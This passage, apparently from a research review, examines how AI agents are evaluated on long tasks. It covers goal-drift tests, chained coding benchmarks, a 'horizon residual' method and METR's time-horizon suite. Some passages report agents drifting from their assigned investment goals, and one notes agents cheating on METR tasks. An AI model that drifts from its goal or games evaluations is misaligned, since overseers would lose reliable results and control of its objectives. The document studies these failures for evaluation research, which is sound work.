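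The baseline run shows that an agent can choose suitable stocks when nobody pushes it to do otherwise. But the agent starts that run with an empty portfolio, so the run doesn't test whether it can sell a large one. Arike and colleagues report that more complex portfolios do not explain the failures to sell. When asked at the end to state its goal, Sonnet never named a misaligned one, but GPT-4o mini usually did, so GPT-4o mini's poor trades were probably not just clumsy attempts to pursue the original goal.

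### Newer models and inherited drift

Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare future models, because Sonnet already scored close to zero drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) confirms this limitation. GPT-4o-mini drifted under 30 steps of pressure, but every newer model tested, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, stayed at almost zero.

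The differences reappeared when each model took over from GPT-4o-mini after 30 steps of drift. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. This is a fair test of what happens when one agent inherits another's work, but it is weaker evidence about how a model behaves over a long run of its own, since a model that doesn't drift would not produce such a history. All of these runs also continued the same GPT-4o-mini history, so the results may depend on what it contained.

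Menon and colleagues also changed the score. Arike and colleagues measure the agent's investments over the whole period, so an early lapse stays in the total even if the agent later corrects itself. The newer measure uses the agent's position at each step:

*D* = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*S* − *M*) / *T*

Here *S* is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, *M* is the money in other stocks, and *T* is the total budget. If the agent has $80 of its $100 in the right stocks and $20 in the wrong ones, *D* is 0.2. If it then moves the $20 into the right stocks, *D* falls to zero, so the curve shows both the departure from the goal and the return to it.

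In the goal-switching version, GPT-4o-mini completed the temporary phase and ten more steps before another model took over. After a 16-step temporary phase, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably returned to zero drift within ten steps. After a 32-step phase, only GPT-5.1 did. Most of the others identified the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old stocks. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt explicitly requires the agent to use its entire budget. It could also be a failure of execution, since these models had identified the correct goal.

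The effect depends heavily on the environment. In a second test, the agent orders a queue of emergency patients and has to put insured patients first, while messages and deaths push it to prioritise the most severe cases. Most models recovered in this test after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. Menon and colleagues suggest this may be because the task is simpler. Another possible reason is that the agent can fix a queue by re-sorting it, without first selling anything. The models may also have an existing tendency for or against putting insured patients first, which a drift score can't separate from the effect of the history.

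### UltraHorizon: discovering hidden rules

In Luo, Zhang and colleagues' *UltraHorizon* (2025), an agent must find out how an unfamiliar environment works. One environment is a grid with five letters, each with a hidden rule. Landing on A, for example, adds two points if the number of steps so far is divisible by three, and otherwise subtracts one. An agent that lands on A twice and loses a point each time may conclude too early that A always subtracts a point. In the other environments, the agent works out how letter sequences change or how an alien organism inherits its traits. It can take notes and run Python code. At the end it describes the rules, and another language model scores the answer.

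Standard UltraHorizon runs average more than 35,000 tokens and 60 tool calls. Only the genetics task matches the headline figures for the heaviest setting, which are over 200,000 tokens and 400 calls. The heaviest runs on the grid task averaged 67,000 to 97,000 tokens and about 250 to 260 calls. The ICML 2026 abstract by Luo and colleagues reports much higher scores for human participants, so the tasks are solvable. But part of the gap may arise because people are better at designing experiments, which would help them in a short task too.

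To separate length from the difficulty of finding a rule, Luo and colleagues varied the number of hidden rules on the grid and set no limit on how long GLM-4.5 could explore. They give the score as a percentage of the maximum, which is 20 points per rule. The last row converts it to points.

| Hidden rules | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (% of maximum) | 34.4 | 14.1 | 9.4 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
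| Points | 6.9 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

From two rules onwards, the agent earned the same number of points however many rules there were, and the percentage fell only because the maximum rose. Luo and colleagues nevertheless read the falling percentages as evidence that agents struggle mainly to sustain reasoning and memory over longer tasks. Additional rules do seem to hurt performance, since an agent that handled each one equally well would earn more points when there were more to find. This is possibly because the agent investigated each rule less. It made about 46 tool calls with one rule and 88 with five, or fewer than 18 per rule. Even with a single rule, it earned only about a third of the available points, so much of the difficulty was present before more rules were added.

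Low scores also make it hard to measure the effect of a longer run. On the grid, GLM-4.5 averaged 7.30 points out of 100 with a budget of 125 steps and 6.56 with 150. With 32 runs per budget, finding one more rule in a single run changes the average by about 0.6 points, so this drop is very weak evidence that extra information overwhelms the agent. In the genetics task, DeepSeek-V3 made 12 tool calls instead of 71 when it could stop at any time, and its score rose slightly.

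Luo and colleagues call an agent's tendency to stick with early assumptions and familiar actions "in-context locking". They identified it by reading transcripts, and support it with a decline in entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The transcripts are the better evidence, because entropy would also fall if the agent had correctly worked out a rule and become more certain, or if its messages had settled into a fixed format.

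UltraHorizon also tested a remedy. When the history approached the context window limit, everything except the system prompt was deleted and the agent was told to read its own notes. GLM-4.5 did better with this method than with simple scaling. That fits the idea that old material was hurting its performance, although being told to review its notes may have helped in itself.

### Measuring what happens during the run

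A final balance combines the results of every day, so very different runs can end with almost the same score. Suppose two vending agents each start with $500. One earns $40 a day after costs for 200 days, then stops working and loses $2 a day for the remaining 165, finishing with $8,170. The other earns a steady $21 a day all year and finishes with $8,165. The agent that stopped working scores slightly higher, and both would pass if the pass mark were $8,000.

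Daily sales figures would show it immediately. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, tracks how performance changes over time, and cites other tests that measure progress along the way or trace gains and losses to particular actions. A tester can also give the agent the same small problem at fixed points, such as a late delivery in the first, sixth and eleventh months. If the agent handles the first one well and the last one badly, a lack of basic skill is unlikely to explain the change, provided the rest of the business is in a similar state.

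Evaluations need to measure recovery separately from overall success. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites tests in which agents had high success rates overall but adapted slowly or recovered poorly after a change of goal. Testers could measure recovery by counting the steps until an agent returns to its assigned goal. According to the same review, testers still lack an agreed criterion for distinguishing drift from reasonable adaptation. They therefore have to decide before the run which changes the instructions allow. For example, a vending agent that stops selling sandwiches because nobody buys them is still pursuing its original goal with a different plan.

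Testing a fresh agent can help show whether a failure comes from the long history or from a lack of competence. For example, a tester could save the state of the business on day 200 and let one copy of the agent continue as before. Another copy would start with the same cash, stock and unanswered emails, but with an empty context and no old notes. If the fresh copies usually succeed where the continuing ones fail, something in the history is probably responsible. If both fail, the agent may be unable to do the job, or the business may be beyond saving.

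The comparison has to give the fresh agent the information it legitimately needs. In the investment test, this is the old portfolio and the current goal. In UltraHorizon, it is all the recorded observations, but none of the previous agent's guesses about the rules.

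## Chained software tasks: comparing a continuous run with its separate stages

Because testers can easily save and restore a software repository and check each stage of the work with tests, they can run the same coding task from correct code and from the code an agent left behind. Several benchmarks from 2026 make comparisons of this kind, and agents do much worse when they have to build on their own earlier work. How much of that drop is a long-horizon failure depends on what the testers count.

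### ChainSWE: the same bugs from two starting points

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) links 304 real bug reports from 54 Python projects into 100 chains. The bugs in each chain appear in the order developers fixed them, and the fixes touch overlapping files, functions or classes. Of the 100 chains, 97 have three bugs.

In oracle mode, the tester resets the repository before each bug and applies the developers' fixes for all earlier bugs. In sequential mode, the agent starts each bug with the code it left after the previous one, but in a new conversation.

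Across seven models and three ways of managing context, agents solved 58.9% of the bugs in oracle mode and 36.5% in sequential mode. The table shows how the gap changes along three-bug chains.

| Model | Starting code | Bug 1 | Bug 2 | Bug 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Correct | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Agent's own | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Correct | 60.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
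| Claude Opus 4.7 | Agent's own | 60.0% | 38.0% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Correct | 44.3% | 48.8% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Agent's own | 44.7% | 24.7% | 15.1% |

When each bug starts from correct code, the success rate rises along the chain, so later bugs are not harder in themselves. The first bug is a useful check because both modes start it from the same code, and their success rates on it are almost equal.

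The agent begins every bug with an empty context, so a growing conversation can't explain the drop. In a third mode, Jin and colleagues kept the conversation from bug to bug, and the average barely changed, at 36.9%. Only GPT-5.5 clearly improved, from 42.2% to 46.8%. The problem seems to be mostly in the code left by earlier fixes. In a chain from the MONAI project, the developers' fix spans five files, but the agent changed only the two that the bug report named. A later test failed even though the agent had edited the right file correctly. In another chain, the agent rewrote three unrelated files while fixing an early bug. A later bug concerned two of those files, and all eight of its tests failed. Among the failures that Jin and colleagues could trace to a single shared file, omissions outnumber unnecessary edits by about nine to one.

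They also examined 663 sequential failures on second and third bugs. In 318 cases (48%), the same system had solved the bug from correct code. They attribute all of these failures to the accumulated changes, but some are probably due to chance. If an agent had an even chance of solving every bug from any starting code, it would have solved half of its failed bugs in the other mode even if history had no effect. Real bugs vary more in difficulty than that, so chance presumably explains much less than half. Counting how often the same thing happens with first bugs, which have no earlier changes, would show how much. The 663 failures seem to be only part of the total, because the published success rates imply about 900 failures on second and third bugs.

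### SWE-Milestone: larger stages and partial credit

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses larger stages, called milestones. A milestone is a group of code changes that together deliver one piece of functionality, and it touches 27 files on average. The benchmark has 98 milestones from seven projects in five programming languages. In continuous evaluation, the agent keeps developing one codebase and receives each milestone after finishing its prerequisites. In independent evaluation, every milestone starts from the developers' code.

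Frontier models score over 80% on independent milestones, but the best score in a continuous run is 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 93.2% on independent milestones and 21.1% in a continuous run.

These scores are averages of partial credit, so they can't serve as probabilities of success. For each milestone, recall is the share of required new tests that the agent makes pass. If *f* is the number of tests it fixed and *b* the number of existing tests it broke, then

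precision = (*f* + 1) / (*f* + *b* + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that fixes 15 of 20 required tests and breaks 16 existing tests has a recall of 75%, a precision of 50% and a score of 60%. It could score 60% on every milestone without completing any. In continuous evaluation, Gemini 3 Pro fully completes the highest share of milestones, at only 13.37%, but its score of 24.25% is well below Opus's.

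A single mistake may also count many times. Each milestone has an average of 6,218 tests for existing behaviour, so a test that the agent breaks early and never repairs can lower its precision at many later milestones. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that agents kept implementing new features at a fairly steady rate while precision levelled off as old breakages accumulated.

The two settings differ in the agent's context and effort as well as in the code. In continuous evaluation, the agent carries its history forward, with compaction. Around the middle of a sequence, it typically used about 17% fewer turns than on the same milestone alone, probably because it already knew the codebase. The gap between 80% and 38% combines all of these effects.

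### From separate stages to a prediction

Both benchmarks show that earlier work affects later work, but neither gap shows whether agents complete whole sequences less often than their results on separate stages would predict.

Suppose an agent solves each of three bugs 65% of the time when starting from correct code, and any failure causes all later bugs to fail too. Working in sequence, it solves the first bug 65% of the time, the second 42% and the third 27%. Its average of 45% is 20 points below its average from correct code, but it completes 27% of whole chains, the rate expected from error compounding (0.65³ ≈ 0.27). If it has made no mistakes so far, it does as well on the next bug as it would from correct code. The solve rates in ChainSWE fall in much the same way.

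The horizon residual of Peng and colleagues compares whole runs with a prediction for them. The tester divides a task into stages, each with a condition that a verifier can check, such as "the integration tests pass". The tester starts the agent at a checkpoint before each stage, with all earlier stages complete. A checkpoint specifies the state of the environment, the history the agent can see, any information it receives about the stage, and its budget. The agent and its scaffold must be the same as in the full task.

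Let *q*ᵢ be the agent's success rate on stage *i* from its checkpoint. If every stage is necessary and the checkpoints fit together into one possible run, the expected success rate for the full task is

*E* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

An agent with rates of 90% and 80% on two stages should complete both 72% of the time. If *O* is the success rate observed in full runs, the residual is the natural logarithm of the ratio:

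*R* = ln(*E* / *O*)

The residual is positive when full runs succeed less often than expected from the separate stages, and negative when they succeed more often. The tester should calculate *E* before running the full task, so that the full run's result can't influence the choice of stages.

The residual can also be divided among the stages. Let *r*ᵢ be the success rate on stage *i* in full runs that have passed all earlier stages. The observed rate *O* is the product of these rates, so

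*R* = ln(*q*₁ / *r*₁) + ln(*q*₂ / *r*₂) + … + ln(*q*ₙ / *r*ₙ)

### The four-repair example

In the four-repair example from the start of this report, the agent's 80% success rate on each repair gives an *E* of 41%, and *O* is 10%. The residual is ln(0.41 / 0.10) = 1.41, so full runs succeed about a quarter as often as predicted.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the sum with terms of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 for the four repairs. The other columns below follow from these values, assuming 50 full runs.

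| Repair | Success from a checkpoint | Full runs that reach it | Success in those runs | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50 | 65% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 80% | 33 | 49% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 80% | 16 | 44% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 80% | 7 | 72% | 0.1 |

The third repair has the largest term, so it is a sensible place to start looking. But the cause may be earlier, such as an edit during the first repair that passed its own tests and caused trouble only later. The term in the last row is also very uncertain because it depends on just seven runs.

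The uncertainty of the whole residual is easier to estimate. If the tester makes *m*ᵢ independent attempts at stage *i* and *m*₀ independent full runs, the variance is approximately

Var(*R*) ≈ Σ (1 − *q*ᵢ) / (*m*ᵢ*q*ᵢ) + (1 − *O*) / (*m*₀*O*)

With 50 attempts at each repair, each repair contributes 0.2 / (50 × 0.8) = 0.005 to the variance, and the four together contribute 0.02. The 50 full runs contribute 0.9 / (50 × 0.1) = 0.18. The total variance is 0.20, so the standard error is 0.45 and the 95% interval is about 0.53 to 2.29, which means the predicted success rate is between 1.7 and 10 times the observed one. This is enough to conclude that the agent does worse than predicted, but the interval is too wide to determine by how much.

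Nine tenths of the variance comes from the full runs, because only about five of them succeed. Doubling the attempts at each repair would hardly narrow the interval. Increasing the full runs from 50 to 200 would narrow it to about 0.91 to 1.91, but full runs are expensive. A single evaluation on SWE-Milestone costs about $500 with a model like Claude Opus 4.5, so 50 would cost about $25,000. With too few runs, the residual may be undefined, because *O* may be zero. An agent with a 10% success rate has a 12% chance of failing every one of 20 runs.

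The formula assumes that all attempts are independent, so it usually overstates the estimate's precision when stages and full runs come from the same few tasks. Peng and colleagues recommend a bootstrap instead, in which the tester repeatedly resamples whole tasks and recalculates the residual.

### A rough estimate from ChainSWE

Jin and colleagues report how often every bug in a chain passed. The average was 20.0% in oracle mode, where each bug had its own run from correct code, and 17.0% in sequential mode. They don't calculate a residual, but taking these rates as expected and observed success gives ln(20.0 / 17.0), or 0.16. The gap between the two modes is 22 percentage points per bug and three points for whole chains.

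Whole-chain success was lower in sequential mode for 17 of the 21 combinations of model and context management, so sequential mode probably has a small real deficit. The 95% interval for any single combination would extend about 0.6 in each direction. Whole-chain results are more informative than per-bug rates about whether a continuous run is harder than its parts, although Jin and colleagues consider whole-chain results less informative because one missed bug fails the chain.

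The calculation has to combine results within each chain before averaging. Multiplying GPT-5.5's average rates for the three positions in oracle mode gives a predicted completion rate of 33%, but all the separate runs passed in only 24% of chains. GPT-5.5 completed 23% in sequential mode, so the residual would be 0.37 using the multiplied averages and 0.04 using the results combined within each chain. The two methods probably differ because Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, solved more than half of the bugs from correct code. This probably removed many chains with several very hard bugs but kept those with just one, which is enough to prevent a model from completing the chain.

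A later study helps explain why the whole-chain gap is so small. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five coding systems, each with two models, worked through 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from real Python projects. They attempted each later task twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from their own. The table shows how often the new tests and all earlier tests passed.

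| Condition of the agent's own starting code | Task pairs | From developers' code | From agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All later tasks | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Agents did about as well starting from their own code, when it was sound, as from the developers' code. This comparison is similar to Peng and colleagues' comparison of *q*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ, and ln(54.3 / 56.6) is only −0.04. After Pan and colleagues removed tasks that they could not check or that earlier changes had already solved, agents still did 2.7 points better from their own code (95% interval −0.5 to 6.1).

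Most of the overall loss therefore involves failures that the agent inherited and almost never repaired. Nobody had asked it to repair them, and some of the loss comes from the scoring rule that a task can't pass while an old test still fails. When only the new task's tests are counted, the overall gap falls from 14.0 points to 5.6. On the first task in each sequence, where both settings start from the same code, the scores differed by only 1.8 points, in the opposite direction.

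The study is good evidence about inherited code over three short tasks. It can't detect context loss or drift within a long session, because the agent begins each task in a new session. The result may not hold for longer sequences, or for larger changes, since developers changed a median of 17 lines in these tasks.

### What a checkpoint changes

A checkpoint can give the agent information it would otherwise have to find for itself. For example, an agent told to update the storage code to match a new schema doesn't have to discover that the storage code needs changing. ChainSWE's oracle mode also adds the developers' tests for earlier bugs to the repository, where the agent might read them. This information raises the predicted success rate and can make a continuous run look worse by comparison. Peng and colleagues suggest testing stages both with their specific goals and with only the goal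 of the full task.

Budgets can have a similar effect. An agent allowed 100 turns for each of four separate stages has 400 turns in total, so it may fail a continuous run limited to 200 because it runs out of turns. ChainSWE avoids this by allowing 100 turns and 30 minutes per bug in both modes. Where that is impossible, the tester can run the comparison twice, once with equal budgets per stage and once with equal total budgets.

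The separate stages may also use incompatible designs. Suppose an agent names a database field "client_id" in the first stage, while the developers named it "customer_id". Both names may be valid, but if the second stage starts from a checkpoint built from the developers' solution, the agent is tested on code it would not have written. The product of the two success rates then describes a run in which the field's name changes between stages, which could not happen in a continuous run. To avoid this, the tester can require one fixed design or build each later checkpoint from the agent's own successful solutions.

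The product also assumes that a failed stage ends the run. Suppose tests reveal every failed repair in the four-repair task, and a second attempt succeeds half the time. The chance of completing each repair rises from 80% to 90%, and the expected rate for all four rises from 41% to 66%. If full runs succeed 41% of the time, the simple product gives a residual of zero and misses a real loss, while comparing with the 66% rate gives a residual of 0.47. When agents can retry or take different routes, the tester needs a model of how they move between states, including how often they recover from a failed state.

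A task can usually be divided in several reasonable ways, so Peng and colleagues advise repeating the calculation with several divisions and sets of checkpoints, all chosen in advance. If the sign of the residual changes, they would report the range and draw no conclusion. Identifying the cause of a positive residual requires an intervention, such as repairing the code or replacing the history, as in the running-total experiment. Verifier errors can also be large enough to hide a small residual.

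*Benchmarking the Residual* is a position paper that proposes this procedure without carrying it out. It compares nine earlier studies, including ChainSWE and SWE-Milestone, and finds that several use parts of the procedure but none uses all of it. Pan and colleagues come close to the full procedure by using paired runs, but they don't predict the success of whole sequences or test several kinds of checkpoint. Peng and colleagues accept that their case would be much weaker if the residual added nothing to a simple comparison between continuous and reset runs. The ChainSWE figures suggest that it does add something, because the same runs look so different under the two measures.

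### SWE-Marathon: compaction as a cause or a symptom

When dividing a very large project into stages isn't practical, testers often look for features that failed runs have in common. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 projects that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, such as building a C compiler or a Slack-like chat service. It tested 13 combinations of model and scaffold over 1,300 runs, and each combination completed less than 30% of its runs.

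In the Terminus 2 scaffold, none of the 71 scored runs with compaction passed, compared with 8.9% of those without it. If compaction made no difference and the runs were independent, a result this extreme would occur about 0.1% of the time.

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the difference could arise even if compaction does no harm. If an agent either solved a project within its first context window or got stuck and kept trying until the window was full, every run with compaction would fail, even with perfect summaries. Harder projects also tend to produce longer runs. In one project, a rewrite of a robotics program, successful runs used a median of 2.2 million tokens and failed runs used a median of 9.0 million. In another, the two medians were almost the same.

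The pass rate of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fell from 41.9% to 3.2% as the longest series of identical tool calls in a run increased. Desai and colleagues take this repetition as evidence that behaviour gets worse inside a long context. But the agent may have repeated itself simply because it couldn't solve the problem, as with the repeated mistakes that Sinha and colleagues counted.

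Comparing the same trained models with compaction on and off is more informative. *CompactionRL* (2026) did this on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports. With a 64,000-token context limit, compaction lowered one model's success rate from 52.5% to 48.2%. With an 80,000-token limit, it raised another's from 58.3% to 62.5%. Compaction can therefore hurt or help, depending on whether the information it loses matters more than the extra steps it allows.

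Chen and colleagues also forced compaction on tasks that their agent had already solved three times. Even the best model they tested then completed only 68.5% of the tasks, which is much better evidence of harm than the correlation in SWE-Marathon. The size of the effect may depend on the scaffold, though. Salle and colleagues used only one scaffold and warn that other summarisation prompts or memory systems may behave differently.

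### SlopCodeBench: code that passes but gets worse

Code can also become harder to maintain while its tests still pass. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives new requirements and continues from its own code, without its earlier conversation. The requirements describe only what the program should do, so the agent must choose the design. One problem begins with a tool for searching Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic fixes and finally three more languages. An agent that starts with Python-specific logic may have to rewrite much of it later.

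Orlanski and colleagues call the concentration of complex logic in a few functions structural erosion. They start from cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and rises with every branch. Each function then has a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with 100 lines and a complexity of 20, which gives a mass of 200. Its other ten functions each have 25 lines and a complexity of 4, and their masses also add up to 200, so the program's erosion is 50%. A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

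Erosion increased during 77% of the runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. In one problem, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints, partly because the agent wrote nearly identical branches for each of seven options. Erosion averaged 0.68 in agents' code and 0.34 in 473 open-source Python projects, and it increased in 53% of the projects' histories. This comparison is loose because each checkpoint adds features to a small new program, while the changes sampled from existing projects can be any size.

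GPT-5.5's pass rate depends heavily on which tests it must pass. It passed the main tests at 66.8% of checkpoints, all the new tests at 28.1%, and all tests, including those from earlier checkpoints, at 14.8%. None of these figures measures the quality of the code. A tester who looked only at the main tests could miss the broken older features and the growing main function.

It is less clear that worse code causes later failures. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid wasteful and overcomplicated code, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints where it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Pan and colleagues found no link between six properties of an agent's earlier changes, including their size and complexity, and failure on the next task when the inherited code passed its tests. Both studies cover short sequences, and poor structure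 might matter more after dozens of changes, or to people who read the code. A direct test would give fresh agents the same new task in two versions of a program that pass the same tests, one eroded and one cleaned up by a developer.

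## METR's time-horizon suite: what happens when models outgrow the tasks

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, orders whole tasks by how long they take a person, then estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, called the agent's time horizon. Its chart of time horizons is among the best-known measures of AI progress. By early 2026, the best agents were solving so many of the longest tasks that METR could no longer estimate their time horizons with any precision.

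### From human times to a horizon

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on each task and has agents attempt the same tasks, usually several times each. An automatic scorer marks each attempt as a success or failure. The easiest tasks take a person a few seconds. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives two examples from the long end of the range. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes a person about eight hours, and fixing the control algorithm of a four-wheeled robot takes about 30 hours.

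METR then fits a logistic curve for each agent. If *t* is the human time in minutes and *p* is the probability that the agent succeeds, then

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. It equals α for a one-minute task and falls by β each time the task length doubles. At the 50% horizon the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, and at the 80% horizon the odds are 4. The two crossing points are therefore

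log₂ *t*₅₀ = α / β

log₂ *t*₈₀ = (α − ln 4) / β

For an agent with α = 4 and β = 0.5, the 50% horizon is 2⁸ minutes, or about 4.3 hours, and the 80% horizon is about 37 minutes.

The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same fitted curve, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. METR (2026) acknowledged this in a January note on the method's limitations. If an agent gets better at very long tasks, the curve becomes flatter, and the agent's 80% horizon can fall even though it has not become worse at any task.

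Something like this may have happened with Claude Opus 4.6. The figures below, with 95% intervals in brackets, come from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, reproduced in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min (27–170) |

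From GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled, but the 80% horizon rose by only 6%. The two horizons imply a β of 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and 0.41 for Opus 4.6. Someone who wants to hand over work without checking every result would hardly notice a difference between the two models, despite the large increase in the headline 50% horizon.

### Why the crossing point disappears

To locate the 50% point, a tester needs tasks that the agent usually solves and tasks it usually fails. The following invented suite has 20 tasks that take four hours and 20 that take 16 hours. With only two lengths, the logistic curve passes through both observed success rates, so the 50% point is easy to calculate by hand.

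A weaker agent solves 15 of the four-hour tasks and 5 of the 16-hour tasks. Its log odds are 1.10 and −1.10, so the curve crosses zero halfway between the two lengths on the logarithmic scale, at eight hours. A stronger agent solves 19 and 17, respectively. Its log odds are 2.94 and 1.73, a fall of 0.60 per doubling of task length. At that rate, its log odds would reach zero 2.87 doublings past 16 hours, at 117 hours, which is about seven times the length of the longest task. The table shows how the results change if either agent solves slightly more or fewer of the 16-hour tasks.

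| Agent | 16-hour tasks solved | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 4 of 20 | 7.4 h |
| Weaker | 5 of 20 | 8.0 h |
| Weaker | 6 of 20 | 8.7 h |
| Stronger | 16 of 20 | 55 h |
| Stronger | 17 of 20 | 117 h |
| Stronger | 18 of 20 | 943 h |
| Stronger | 19 of 20 | None |

One extra success changes the weaker agent's horizon by less than an hour and multiplies the stronger agent's by eight. With two extra successes, the stronger agent does equally well at both lengths, so its curve is flat and never reaches 50%. The data still show that the stronger agent's horizon is probably well above 16 hours, but not whether it is 50 hours or 1,000.

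METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws task families, tasks and runs at random, with repeats allowed, and refits the curve each time. The 95% interval contains the middle 95% of the results. Near the suite's ceiling, the upper end depends on a handful of failures. If an agent fails only two of the very long tasks in a suite of 228, about 13% of the redrawn suites contain neither task, ignoring the grouping into families. In those suites, the agent appears to have no limit within the range tested. Only 2.5% of results lie above the upper end of the interval, so these cases are enough to push it far out, while the lower end barely moves.

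### The ceiling in Time Horizon 1.1

METR released Time Horizon 1.1 in early 2026, partly to keep models from outgrowing its tasks. It removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and added 73, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. These changes lowered the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

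Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and the next models soon reached that range. According to Lee, the interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing a single task could change the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. (The 14.5-hour figure probably predates a correction METR made in March.) When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it gave only a lower bound of at least 16 hours. A lower bound is a reasonable way to report a result at the ceiling, but it can't show how much better one model is than another.

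When models outgrow an ordinary test, readers can see that scores have stopped rising. Lee notes that since 2024 leading models have clustered between 88% and 93% on MMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions, and that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. On METR's chart, the estimates can keep rising after the tasks have stopped distinguishing between models, and readers can detect the problem only from the width of the interval.

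Small scoring decisions also have large effects near the ceiling. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the agent cheated. Presumably the lowest figure counts those runs as failures and the highest counts them as successes. The two higher figures are far longer than the longest task, so they are extrapolations of the kind in the table above. Treating any of the three as the model's horizon requires first deciding what should count as a success.

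Changing the tasks also moves the trend, even for models well below the ceiling. With the new suite, METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. It had no rigid rule for choosing them, so it is hard to say which trend is closer to the truth.

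The scaffold made less difference. METR moved its tests to new software at the same time and compared five models on the old tasks under both the old and new software. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under the old software. With the move, o3's time horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes, but these changes are small compared with the confidence intervals.

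### Who is timed, and for how long

A time horizon is only as accurate as the human completion times used to calculate it. METR times people who know the field but have no earlier experience with the particular task or codebase. A "four-hour task" therefore takes a competent newcomer four hours, while someone who maintains the code every day might need far less.

The recruitment details come from HCAST, the collection that supplies most of the suite's tasks longer than one minute. As Witkin summarises them in *Against the METR graph*, METR recruited 140 engineers, mostly through its staff's professional networks. The engineers typically had more than three years of experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities.

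METR usually has about four people attempt each task. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). Leaving out the failures can make a task look shorter than it is. Suppose two people finish in two and eight hours, and two others give up after ten. The geometric mean of the successful times is √(2 × 8), or four hours, although half the people hadn't finished after ten. Counting the ten-hour failures as finishing times would give 6.3 hours, which is still too low, since those two people would have needed more than ten hours, and nobody knows how much more.

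METR applies the same 50% threshold to every agent, although people also fail some tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing an agent's success rate at each task length with that of the people who were timed. The horizon is then the longest task length at which the agent is still more reliable than they are. Measured this way, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. This measure is useful for judging whether an agent or a hired programmer is more likely to finish a job. But it depends on how often people gave up, which may reflect their patience and pay as well as their skill.

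Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. These estimates are concentrated among the longest tasks, which matter most for current models. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR measured human times for five. In the old suite, it had measured times for six of the 14 tasks that long.

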